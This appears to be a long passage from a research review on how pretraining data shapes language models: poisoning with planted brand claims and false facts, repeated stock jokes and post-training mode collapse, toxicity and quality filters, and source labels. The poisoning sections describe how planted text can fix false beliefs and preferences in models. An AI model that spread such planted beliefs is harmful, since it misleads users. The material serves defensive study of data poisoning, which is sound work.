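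The team also tested each base model in the format of its planted texts, but tested the fine-tuned models in the chat format used for assistants. Some of the preference may remain after fine-tuning and appear only when the prompt looks like a web page, which would matter if someone asked an assistant to continue a forum thread, for example. Testing the fine-tuned models in both formats would show how much of the drop after fine-tuning comes from the change of format.

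An earlier experiment found more persistence in larger models. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, devised the test of brand preferences and supplied the three pairs that Graf's team used. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of which were planted. They used 50 product comparisons and 50 factual ones, always planting the wrong answer to the factual questions. They report that the planted beliefs still had a measurable effect after both stages of post-training, supervised fine-tuning and then training on preferences between answers. For instance, one of their 7-billion-parameter models answered that Texas is slightly smaller than California.

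Zhang, Rando and colleagues wrote their planted documents as chats, using the markup of five existing assistants. That may have helped the effect last, and it makes the documents even less like comments. But it also means the decline in Graf and colleagues' largest models might not continue at greater sizes. Graf and colleagues used only one fine-tuning recipe and models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is tiny for a current assistant.

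### Brand preference and tone

The experiment is still the most direct evidence that comment-like text can change what a model prefers. The team controlled the amount of planted text and had clean models to compare against. But the models learned something very close to what the texts stated. After training on many statements that Citroën is better than Renault, a base model gives a higher probability to new sentences making the same claim.

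The test could not have detected a change in tone. The two answers to each question differ only in the names, so if a model had become pushier or ruder, the probability of both would have changed in much the same way. The planted texts also had little distinctive tone for a model to learn. They were calm and grammatical and read like a buyer's guide, with no links, insults or exclamation marks.

Similarly, the experiment did not test persona, because nobody asked the models to describe themselves or give advice in their own words. A model that slightly favours Boeing in a forced comparison might never mention Boeing in conversation. The experiment also did not check whether the models had become more commercial in general, for example by recommending a purchase when someone asks how to fix a chair. Evidence of such a broad change would have to include products that the planted texts never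 mentioned.

Some evidence also suggests that cleaning can remove a comment's style while keeping its claim. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages in better prose before training. Graf and colleagues tried this on 300 documents with planted product claims, asking GPT-4o mini to paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The claim survived in 65.3% of the documents, but it kept its question-and-answer form in only 34.3%. A model trained on the rewritten pages could still learn which brand the commenter preferred, with much less exposure to the way commenters write.

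## ChatGPT's 25 stock jokes

In the brand-preference experiments, post-training mostly weakened what the models had learned from planted text. It may have had the opposite effect on jokes, making a few puns that circulate on the web nearly the only ones a model tells.

The best-known evidence dates from January 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old. Jentzsch and Kersting (2023), in *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, asked it for a joke a thousand times. They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and started a new conversation each time. One wording sometimes produced several jokes, so they ended up with 1,008. Removing exact repeats left 348 answers, and ignoring opening remarks and formatting left 128. They then grouped different wordings of the same pun and found that 25 jokes made up about nine-tenths of the total. (The paper gives the number as 917 in one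 place and 909 in another, and the counts in its list add up to 920, but all three come to 90% or 91%.)

The most common joke, about a scarecrow who won an award for being outstanding in his field, appeared 140 times. Jokes about a tomato that saw the salad dressing, a math book with too many problems, and atoms that "make up everything" appeared 122, 121 and 119 times. These four jokes accounted for half of the answers. Based on the published counts, two randomly chosen answers had about a 1 in 13 chance of containing the same joke.

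Jentzsch and Kersting wondered whether OpenAI had written a fixed list of jokes into the system. But a program picking at random from a list would use each joke about equally often, and ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke 28 times as often as the one about an alligator in a vest. ChatGPT also altered its jokes. In one existing joke, a man puts his watch in a blender to make time fly. ChatGPT twice had him put in his money instead, which ruins the pun. When asked for jokes about machine learning, it used the same question-and-answer form with new material, such as a neural network that went to therapy because it was "suffering from overfitting".

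ChatGPT gave valid explanations for 23 of the 25 jokes. It had trouble with the one about the chicken that crosses the playground to get to the other slide, and brought up sliding in baseball. It also made up an explanation for a meaningless pun about a cookie. Jentzsch and Kersting then rewrote the 25 jokes to remove the wordplay, the question-and-answer form or the silly subject. ChatGPT classified all the originals as jokes, along with some of the versions missing one feature and none of those missing two. So it had learned something about how such jokes work, besides the wording of particular ones.

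### Jokes from newer models

Models from 2025 still repeated stock jokes. The forum post *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?* describes asking o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro once each to "Tell me a funny joke". All three told the joke about atoms. If each had varied its jokes as much as ChatGPT did in 2023, three answers would match less than 1% of the time. This is only an anecdote, and someone who got three different jokes would have had little reason to post about it. When the writer asked each model for five more jokes, only one joke, about skeletons who don't have the guts to fight, appeared on more than one list. It is also among the 25.

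In a larger test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, collected 30 model-written jokes on each of 100 topics from a Reddit forum for dad jokes. They scored variety from 0, if all the answers mean the same thing, to 100, if they have nothing in common. Ordinary requests for one joke averaged 30.0 across the models, compared with 58.8 for requests for five jokes at once and 62.5 for requests for five jokes with their probabilities. In one example, a model was asked five times for a joke about coffee, and each time it answered that the coffee filed a police report because it got mugged, which is number 14 on the 2023 list. The models could evidently produce other jokes, but they rarely did when asked for only one.

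The most common jokes may have changed a little since then. In *Persona Generators* (2026), jokes from standard prompting methods clustered around skeletons, atoms and a snail that walks into a car dealership. Nobody seems to have published a count of the jokes that the leading models of late 2026 tell over a thousand requests, so it is unclear how much of the old list still applies to them.

### Copied jokes in pretraining data

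One explanation is that pretraining had already made these jokes likely. All 25 were on the web before ChatGPT told them, in the same words, and pages of jokes copy from one another. Deduplication would leave most of the copies in place, because jokes are so short. The probability of a joke is a product of two parts:

*p*(joke | request) = *p*(setup | request) × *p*(punchline | setup and request)

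Copying brings the second part, the probability of the punchline given the setup, close to 1. A model trained on thousands of copies will almost always give the stock answer to the question about why scientists don't trust atoms. But how often it tells the joke also depends on the first part, the probability that it produces this setup rather than any other from the web, so a model could memorize a joke and still rarely tell it.

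If copying is the main cause, the 25 jokes should be far more common in web corpora than other well-known jokes, and the most copied should be roughly the ones ChatGPT told most. A base model should also repeat them nearly as often as ChatGPT did. Jentzsch and Kersting couldn't check because they had no access to ChatGPT's training data. Counting the jokes in open corpora is now quite easy with Infini-gram, a search engine developed by Jiacheng Liu that counts exact strings in four corpora totaling 5 trillion tokens, but nobody seems to have published counts for these 25 jokes.

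The closest substitute is *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026), a study of 20,000 stories written by four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI in response to prompts such as "Write a story." Half of the stories had a lighthouse and a quarter had a character called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno then looked for these words in the training data of Olmo 3. "Elias" occurs 4 times per million words in the fiction from its web data, compared with 2,428 times per million in the generated stories. For "lighthouse" the figures are 4.6 and 3,005.

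So a model can strongly favour something that is rare in its pretraining text. That is evidence against copying as a general explanation for repetitive output, but it is weaker evidence for jokes, because the lighthouse stories are newly written each time, while the scarecrow joke is a fixed string that the model could have memorised.

### How post-training narrows the choice

The other explanation is that the base model knows many jokes and post-training reduces them to a few. This could begin with supervised fine-tuning. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, suggest that the model learns the common patterns in a small set of example answers, neglects the rare ones and forgets some of what it knew before. They fine-tuned six models and measured how much the wording of answers to the same prompt overlapped. Overlap rose in eleven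 of twelve comparisons, and the exception was a model that had already been post-trained. For Olmo 2, overlap on short prompts rose from 13.9 to 45.0 out of 100, while a judge's quality rating rose from 3.8 to 4.3 out of 5.

Training on preferences can narrow the output further, because people tend to prefer familiar text. Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model gave its wording a higher probability. To see what this does in training, suppose the reward for an answer *y* is

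*r*(*y*) = merit(*y*) + α log *p*(*y*)

where *p* is the base model's probability and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Preference training raises the reward but penalises the model for moving away from the base model, with a penalty of strength β. The best solution multiplies each base probability by exp(*r*(*y*)/β). Since exp(α log *p*/β) is the same as *p* raised to the power α/β, the new probability is proportional to

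*p*(*y*)^γ × exp(merit(*y*)/β),  with γ = 1 + α/β

If several jokes are equally good, only the first factor distinguishes them, and any γ above 1 favours the jokes that were already more likely.

Suppose a base model tells the atoms joke with probability 0.05 and 95 other jokes with probability 0.01 each. After sharpening, the probability of the atoms joke is

0.05^γ / (0.05^γ + 95 × 0.01^γ) = 5^γ / (5^γ + 95)

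| γ | Atoms joke | All 95 other jokes together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sharpening) | 5% | 95% |
| 2 | 21% | 79% |
| 3 | 57% | 43% |
| 4 | 87% | 13% |
| 5 | 97% | 3% |

When α is twice β, γ equals 3, and a joke that the base model tells once in twenty times becomes the usual answer, without anyone having decided that it was the funniest. If other jokes are nearly as likely, the model keeps telling several, as ChatGPT did. ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke 28 times as often as the alligator joke. At γ = 3, the scarecrow joke would only need to be about three times as likely in the base model to produce that ratio.

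The γ values here are invented. Zhang and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, but they measured probability per token, so those numbers can't go straight into the formula. Jokes also differ in merit. All of ChatGPT's favourites are harmless wordplay, and raters who penalise offensive jokes would push a model toward such puns even if they didn't prefer familiar jokes. Hamilton and Mimno suspect something similar happens with stories, since much of the fiction in Olmo 3's post-training data contains adult material or copyrighted characters, but they did not test this.

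Replies to the forum post suggest another reason why different companies' models tell the same jokes. People publish chatbot answers, and developers train on one another's outputs and on the same public datasets, so a joke that one model often repeats can spread to others. That may well have happened by 2025, but it is a poor explanation for ChatGPT's jokes in January 2023, when there were few ChatGPT conversations to learn from and the model had already been trained.

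### Base models and their post-trained versions

If post-training is the main cause, base models should tell a much wider range of jokes than the assistants made from them. There seems to be no published comparison for jokes, but several exist for other kinds of writing. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed Olmo 3 through its post-training on 15 tasks, with 16 answers to each prompt. The table shows the variety of meaning in its answers after each stage, as a percentage of the base model's. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly.

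| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | −62 | −38 |
| Preference training | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left at the end | 38% | 34% |

Both versions lost about two-thirds of their variety, but at different stages. The Think version was fine-tuned on examples from two other models, and the Instruct version on examples from a broader mix of sources. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and recovered part of the lost variety, so the choice of examples seems to matter as well as the training method. Models that skipped the first two stages and had only reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety.

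In story writing, the base model's 16 answers amounted to about 6.9 distinct stories, and the finished models' to about 2.6. A judge model still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. Zhang and colleagues found a larger loss of variety in poems from a 70-billion-parameter model, whose variety score fell from 45.4 to 20.8 after fine-tuning and to 10.8 after preference training. Base models also wrote more varied continuations of Reddit discussions than their tuned versions did, according to *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026). In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), the larger tuned models generally told less varied stories than the smaller ones, so increasing model size may not solve the problem.

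The loss of variety isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can widen or narrow the range of a model's output, depending on the model and the data. Models also keep some ability to vary their writing. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) covers about 1.1 million poems from 16 models. The models often repeated themselves, but came close to the variety of human poets when requests were rare or unusual.

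A repeated joke is also not good evidence of what a model prefers. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. A model that always tells the atoms joke might not choose it over a fresher one.

On this evidence, post-training probably explains most of the repetition, while pretraining supplies the jokes and perhaps their order of popularity.

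### A test on an open model

Olmo 3 would be a good model to check, because its training text and the model from each stage are public. A researcher could count the 25 jokes in its web data, allowing for different wordings, and do the same for a few hundred other well-known jokes. The comparison is necessary because finding the scarecrow joke 50,000 times would mean little if most old puns were about as common. Counting the jokes in the post-training data would matter too. Hamilton and Mimno found that 3.0% of the stories used for fine-tuning contained one of the models' eleven favourite story words, rising to 8.0% in preference training and 10.9% in reinforcement learning.

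The next step would be to collect a thousand jokes from the base model and from each later version, using the same sampling settings. A base model needs an opening to continue, such as "Here is a joke I heard today:", so the later versions should get that opening as well as an ordinary chat request. Otherwise the format could distort the result, since *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that the chat format typically reduces variety in stories further. If the base model gives the same 25 jokes nine times out of ten, copying is enough to explain the repetition. If it tells hundreds of different jokes and the variety drops after fine-tuning or preference training, post-training is responsible.

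The researcher could also compute each joke's probability before and after preference training. For jokes of equal merit, the sharpening formula implies

log *p*(after) = γ log *p*(before) + constant

so a plot of the two should give a straight line with slope γ. A slope near 1 would mean that there was little sharpening. Jokes far above the line would have gained more than their earlier popularity can explain, either because raters liked them better or because the preference data contained those very jokes, and a search of that data could help to tell which.

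## Filtering or selecting whole kinds of web page

A few stock jokes make up a tiny part of a training corpus, while quality and toxicity filters remove much more, sometimes over half. Several research groups have trained models on the remaining text, and two also measured how often their models wrote something rude or hateful, which is direct evidence about tone.

### Quality filters and toxicity filters

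For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2024) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each, varying the age of the text, its sources or the filters. The models are old and small by current standards, and none was turned into a chat assistant, but the comparison of filters is unusually thorough.

The main filter experiments used C4 without its usual obscenity blocklist. Longpre and colleagues scored each document with two classifiers. The quality classifier, which Google used for its PaLM models, gives scores near 0 to text that resembles Wikipedia or books and near 1 to text that doesn't. Perspective API gives high scores to insults, obscenity and threats. For each classifier, the team chose several cut-offs and trained a new model at each one, after dropping every document that scored above it. They also ran each filter in reverse, dropping the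 lowest-scoring documents.

To test tone, the team used *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), a set of unfinished web texts. Each model continued each text 25 times, and Perspective scored the continuations for toxicity. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, meaning one that scored 0.5 or more. To test detection, they fine-tuned each model on collections of hateful and offensive text and measured how well it separated such text from harmless text. The last two columns give the percentage change from the model trained on unfiltered C4.

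| Documents dropped from C4 | Text kept | Toxic output, ordinary prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts | Detection | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (reversed filter) | 92% | 49.6% | 87.8% | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 84.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | 40.3% | 81.1% | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | 71.3% | −1.6 | −1.3 |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | 65.2% | −1.8 | −2.1 |
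| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | 55.0% | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The strictest filter cut toxic output on ordinary prompts by more than half. The percentages look alarming partly because each prompt gives the model 25 chances to fail. If every continuation has the same probability *q* of being toxic, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation is

1 − (1 − *q*)²⁵

so 41.8% corresponds to a *q* of about 2.1%, and 19.8% to about 0.9%.

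Because Perspective did both the filtering and the scoring, the improvement may be somewhat exaggerated. A model that never trains on documents with high Perspective scores will also write less of the harmless text that Perspective wrongly scores as toxic. But the effect on tone seems real, because filtering with C4's original list of obscenities, which doesn't rely on Perspective, also lowered the share for ordinary prompts, from 41.8% to 31.8%.

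Toxicity filtering made models somewhat worse at detecting toxicity and answering questions. Part of that loss may come from having less text. The published settings imply that every model trained on about 185 billion tokens, while the strictest toxicity filter left only 137 billion, so that model repeated some of its data. Less text can't be the whole explanation, because the strictest quality filter left only 103 billion tokens and question answering still improved slightly.

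#### What quality filtering did to tone

The quality filters come closest to a test of removing spammy pages. Dropping the worst-scoring 9% of C4 raised question-answering scores by 2.7%. Dropping the worst 54% raised them by 0.9% and toxicity detection scores by 1.8%. But toxic output also rose by 7–11% compared with no filtering, roughly averaged across ordinary prompts, toxic prompts and prompts about gender, race or religion.

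That increase is less certain than it looks. Longpre and colleagues report two differing sets of results for unfiltered C4, one alongside the toxicity filters and one alongside the quality filters. On the prompts about gender, race or religion, for instance, 3.9% of continuations were toxic in one set and 3.4% in the other. If the first set is the baseline for both kinds of filter, the increase from quality filtering shrinks to about 3–6%. The reversed quality filter, which dropped the best pages, also raised toxic output, by 9.7%. It would be odd if removing bad pages and removing good pages both made a model's output more toxic, so the unfiltered model may just have scored a little low in the comparison with the quality filters.

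Still, there is no sign that removing low-quality pages made the models more polite. Quality and toxicity were largely unrelated in these corpora. Books scored well on quality but had over four times the average profanity of the Pile, which the team used for other experiments. Removing books from the Pile, only 7% of the text, lowered the combined toxicity score by 6.2%, while removing all its Common Crawl pages, 27% of the text, lowered it by 2.1%. The Pile's builders had extracted those pages with jusText, which deletes many short comments, so this experiment barely tested the effect of comment sections.

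*Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) cites Longpre's study as a warning that overly aggressive removal may make a model more toxic. In that study, though, the toxicity filters made models less toxic, and stricter filters reduced toxicity more. In the C4 experiments, only the quality filters and the reversed toxicity filter increased toxic output.

### Adding text from 4chan

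In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for keeping some toxic text in training data. (Kenneth Li, who led this study, is not the Li of the extractor comparisons.) They trained Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 20.1 billion tokens of C4, then trained further versions with added posts from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training text, in steps of five percentage points. The team kept the amount of C4 the same, so the posts did not displace cleaner text, and trained two models for each mix.

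As in Longpre's experiments, more toxic text generally made the base models more toxic and better at detecting toxicity. Li and colleagues then tried to correct the models' tone, mainly by steering. A language model represents the text it is reading as long lists of numbers. In many of its parts, called attention heads, there is a direction *v* along which toxic and harmless texts separate. During writing, a program shifts the output *x* of the 30 most suitable heads away from the toxic side:

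*x* → *x* − α*v*

where α is the strength of the steering. The model may represent some other feature, such as the topic of medicine, along a direction *u*. Steering changes that feature by α(*u* · *v*). If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, *u* · *v* is close to 0 and steering does little damage. If they overlap, pushing the model away from toxicity also disturbs how it writes about medicine.

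Li and colleagues suggest that a feature that is rare in training overlaps more with others because training does little to give it a direction of its own. In their toy model, which had to fit twelve features into four dimensions, a group of features that was scarce in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap dropped sharply as the team added more examples.

The evidence for this explanation in Olmo-1B is indirect, because the team did not measure overlap in that model. Instead, they trained simple classifiers on each of its 384 heads to recognise toxic text. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average for the model trained on 25% 4chan data than for the one trained only on C4. The difference was larger among the heads with the most accurate classifiers, which are the ones steering uses.

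The table shows the main results. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100. Toxigen is a set of prompts about minorities and other groups. The loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary web text, so a rise means correcting the tone has damaged the model.

| Training text | Correction | Toxigen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| C4 only | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
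| C4 only | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| C4 only | Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| 10% 4chan | Preference training | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the C4 model. With weak steering, it is about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the C4 model with medium steering, and it loses less of its predictive ability. At a loss of around 2.85, however, the two models have similar scores on RealToxicityPrompts, and the 4chan model does better only on Toxigen. The lowest toxicity scores also require steering that greatly reduces predictive ability. At a loss of 3.23, the model gives the correct next token a typical probability of about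 4%, compared with 7% before steering.

The result for preference training may matter more, since developers routinely use it to make assistants. Preference training hardly changed the C4 model's toxicity but cut the 4chan model's score on RealToxicityPrompts from 46.1 to 13.0, with little damage. Supervised fine-tuning gave the 4chan model a much smaller advantage, with a score of 25.8 against the C4 model's 28.0. The benefit of including 4chan text faded when it made up more than 10–15% of the training data.

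#### Keep toxic text or filter it out?

The two studies agree about base models but disagree about what happens after further training. A developer who controls the finished assistant and will certainly correct its tone may do better with a model trained on some toxic text. Longpre's group similarly recommended that pretraining aim for good detection of toxic text and leave the reduction of toxic output to later methods.

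The case for filtering is stronger when later correction might be missing or fail. Anyone can download an open base model and use it without correction. The studies that inspired Li's group found that preference training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text but doesn't remove them, and that further fine-tuning can bring the toxic text back, even by accident. Li and colleagues see this as a reason to improve the model's representation of toxicity, but it could equally be a reason to leave less toxicity there to recover. In the RealToxicityPrompts experiments, further training on cleaner text made unprompted output less toxic, but the models could still respond to prompts with toxic text.

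The C4 baseline may also make adding 4chan data look more helpful than it would be with other corpora. C4 excludes pages with listed obscenities, so even a modest amount of rude text could have taught the model something new. A less strictly filtered corpus may already contain enough rude text. The experiment also covers only toxicity. If sales talk worked the same way, keeping some advertising might make a pushy tone easier to remove, but only if a developer noticed the tone and tried to remove it.

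### Training on one register at a time

Spam and reader comments are mostly not toxic, so it would help to know how large amounts of ordinary advertising or forum talk affect a model. In *Register Always Matters* (2025), Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues at the University of Turku trained models on such text. They used a classifier to sort a large English web corpus by register, a type of text that people write in a particular situation, such as news or song lyrics. They then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens of a single register each, and tested them on nine benchmarks.

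| Training text | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pages that mix instructions and information | 46.5% |
| Random sample of the whole corpus | 45.7% |
| Descriptions of things or people | 45.2% |
| Opinion, such as reviews and opinion blogs | 44.7% |
| Instructions | 44.7% |
| Narrative, such as news and blogs | 44.1% |
| Information, such as wikis | 43.7% |
| Discussion forums | 43.1% |
| Interviews and speeches | 42.2% |
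| News only | 41.8% |
| Advertisements and commercial sites | 39.3% |
| Machine translation | 37.4% |
| Lyrics and poems | 35.8% |

Random guessing would score about 31%, so the model trained on advertising beat chance by a little over half as much as the model trained on the whole corpus. Forums did better than news, and opinion did better than both. Adding opinion text to a mix of instructions and descriptions raised the average from 46.6% to 47.5%, the best result in the study. A model trained on FineWeb also averaged 46.6%.

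Adding forum text to a mix that already included opinion and narrative lowered the average from 47.2% to 46.4%. Myntti and colleagues point out that forum text may not be harmful in itself, because adding any register reduces the share of the others. Each result comes from a single run and the differences are under a point, so the exact order of the better mixes is uncertain.

All nine benchmarks test ability, even the one about social situations. The group did not test whether the advertising model recommends products or whether the forum model argues more readily. The advertising model would be a good place to look for an effect of sales talk on tone, because any effect should be obvious after 100 billion tokens of it. If the effect were hard to find in that model, a few promotional lines per page would be very unlikely to matter.

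### Comment sections and advertising in WebOrganizer

An ordinary corpus contains these kinds of page in much smaller amounts. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) introduced WebOrganizer, a tool for measuring them that gives each page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. A large language model labelled sample pages using their text and URLs, and the team trained a much smaller model on those labels to classify a corpus of 200 billion tokens.

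The format "Comment Section" covers discussion forums and pages of comments on articles or blogs. "Spam / Ads" covers pages that are mainly spam, short advertisements or search keywords, or that have no apparent purpose. Shops' descriptions of their goods count as product pages.

Wettig and colleagues then looked for the mix of formats that would most improve results on two benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects). They trained 512 tiny models on different random mixes and recorded how much probability each model gave to the correct answers. They used these results to fit a statistical model that predicts the score of any mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted score. They limited each format to 6.5 times its original share. The table also shows the formats that remain after filtering with two widely used quality classifiers, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM.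 All figures are percentages of the text.

| Format | Corpus | Best mix for MMLU | Best mix for HellaSwag | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment section | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Spam / ads | 2.2 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Product page | 11.5 | 6.0 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| User review | 1.9 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| News article | 9.0 | 4.5 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 3.9 |
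| Tutorial | 3.6 | 5.3 | 20.2 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Academic writing | 2.7 | 16.8 | 1.9 | 9.7 | 4.9 |

The MMLU mix has no spam but slightly more comment text than the original corpus. The HellaSwag mix has about two-fifths less comment text and keeps more than half of the spam. A third mix, aimed at both benchmarks, had 6.2% comments and almost no spam. A model with about 1.4 billion parameters trained on this third mix averaged 53.4% on nine tests, compared with 51.6% for the original proportions. The proportions of many other formats changed at the same time, so we can't attribute the gain to the lack of spam.

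The last two columns matter more for tone. Models trained on the two filters' output had similar average benchmark scores, 54.2% with FineWeb-Edu and 55.1% with DCLM, but the DCLM selection had nearly three times as much comment text. FineWeb-Edu's classifier scores pages for educational value, while DCLM's scores them for similarity to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, which may be why it selects more discussions. A developer who chose between them on benchmark scores would also be deciding, probably unintentionally, how much the model learns from forum users. Wettig and colleagues did not test whether the two models talk differently.

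### A spam comment on a good page

These percentages leave out most of the comment spam that a reader would recognise. WebOrganizer labels a page with several formats by the most prominent one, so the *Courier*'s whole page counts as a news article, including its widget and comments. The 8.3% for comment sections covers pages that are mostly comments or forum posts, and the 2.2% for spam covers pages that are mostly spam. The labels also contain errors. Even on pages where the large model was confident, the small model's label was different about 8% of the time.

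Filters that score whole documents have the same blind spot. Suppose a quality classifier simply averages over words, and gives the *Courier*'s 400-word article a score of 0.1 (good) and its ten-word spam comment a score of 1 (bad). The page's score is then

(400 × 0.1 + 10 × 1) / 410 ≈ 0.12

which is nowhere near the cut-offs of 0.7 to 0.975 in Longpre's experiments. To reach even 0.7, the page would need 800 words of spam, or eighty such comments. Real classifiers don't average quite so neatly, but a short comment can rarely outweigh a long article, which fits Graf and colleagues' survival estimates.

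Scoring a page in pieces can make a filter more sensitive. When Mendu and colleagues tested Perspective on long web pages, they cut each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. One abusive comment is then enough to make the filter discard the whole page, including the article. Even with this scoring, Perspective found only 51% of the pages that human experts considered toxic. Cleaning line by line, as in the FinerWeb study, can remove the spam and keep the article.

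### Dialects and groups that filters remove

Filters remove good text along with bad, and the loss matters more because it is uneven. The figures that Dodge and colleagues reported for C4's list of obscenities imply that it cut the presence of African American English by 38% relative to white-aligned English.

Word lists do this because they ignore context. A word that is an insult in one community may be ordinary or friendly in another. A classifier can make similar mistakes because it picks up the standards of the people whose ratings it learns from. Longpre and colleagues note that Perspective labels some neutral text as toxic and reflects the values of the people who rated its training examples.

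A quality filter that uses books and Wikipedia as its examples of good writing will tend to favour text by people who write that way. Longpre and colleagues summarise earlier research showing that GPT-3's quality filter favoured text from wealthier postcodes and that its scores did not track factual accuracy or literary acclaim. Specialist writing can also score low. In the Pile, biomedical papers, other academic writing and code all had about a third of the average quality score.

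Filtering can also remove pages that discuss harm without promoting it, such as a report on a riot or advice on preventing suicide. Mendu and colleagues call these pages "topical" and those that promote harm "toxic". By their estimate, toxic pages make up 2.1–4.1% of web corpora and topical pages 3.4–10.6%, so a filter that confuses the two could easily remove more useful pages than harmful ones. They wrote a GPT-4o prompt to make this distinction, but human experts judged that 27% of the pages it flagged as toxic in the hate and violence category were not toxic. They attribute these errors to news reports that quote hateful statements without endorsing them.

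Such losses can affect the finished model. Longpre and colleagues cite studies in which methods for reducing toxicity, including data filters, made models worse at predicting text from underrepresented communities. A developer who filters heavily for a polite tone may therefore get a model worse at processing the everyday language of some of its users.

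## Labelling the source of each page

Leftover spam and boilerplate matter less if a model has learned where such text belongs. It might learn that invitations to subscribe come at the end of blog posts and produce them only there, or it might become slightly more likely to produce them everywhere, including in answers to questions. To test how well models distinguish between sources, researchers have put a label, such as a web address, in front of each training document.

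### Predicting text from its context

A language model learns how likely the next words are given the words before them, so a phrase can be common in the corpus and still be very unlikely in a particular place. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, write the prediction as a sum over the possible sources of the text:

*p*(next words | context) = Σ *p*(next words | context, source) × *p*(source | context)

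The last factor is the probability, judging by the context alone, that the text comes from a given source.

Suppose there are only two sources, blog footers and conversations with an assistant, and "Click here to subscribe" has a probability of 0.2 in a footer and 0.00001 in a conversation.

| Context | Probability that it is a footer | Probability of the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| The copyright line under a blog post | 0.99 | 0.198 |
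| A user's question about boiling eggs | 0.0001 | 0.00003 |
| A question with part of a web page pasted in | 0.05 | 0.01 |

If footers make up 2% of the corpus, the phrase has an average probability of about 0.4%, more than a hundred times its probability after the question about eggs. Training favours distinguishing footers from other text, because a model that gave the phrase 0.4% everywhere would have a loss of 5.5 each time it appeared in a footer, compared with 1.6 for a model that recognised the footer.

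The last row shows that the separation can fail because whoever writes the context also influences the model's estimate of the source. Castillo and colleagues warn that a few Reddit-like sentences could put a model into a "Reddit mode".

The formula also describes an ideal predictor. A real model uses the same parameters for every source, so what it learns from spam could affect the rest of its output, especially if the model is small. The brand-preference experiments in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* are consistent with this. When the planted texts had no question or answer labels, the smallest model kept 9.0 of its 17.7 points of brand preference after fine-tuning, while the two largest kept almost none. However, the team tested the fine-tuned models only in the chat format.

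### Junk data and stored facts

The clearest evidence that a label can help comes from artificial data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of invented people, each with six facts such as a birth date and an employer. Because the facts were random, the researchers could calculate from a model's recall accuracy how many bits it must have stored. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter after training on each biography 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 times.

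Allen-Zhu and Li then made these useful biographies only an eighth of the training text. The rest was junk biographies, drawn from a pool of 100 million people so that few came up often enough to learn. Training lasted eight times as long, so each useful biography still appeared 100 times. Yet the models stored up to 20 times less useful information than without the junk. For a model with 100 million parameters, that would be a drop from roughly 100 million bits to 5 million. Repeating the useful biographies more often made up for most of the loss. Compared with 100 repetitions and no junk, the models stored 3 times less useful information with 300 repetitions and 1.3 times less with 1,000.

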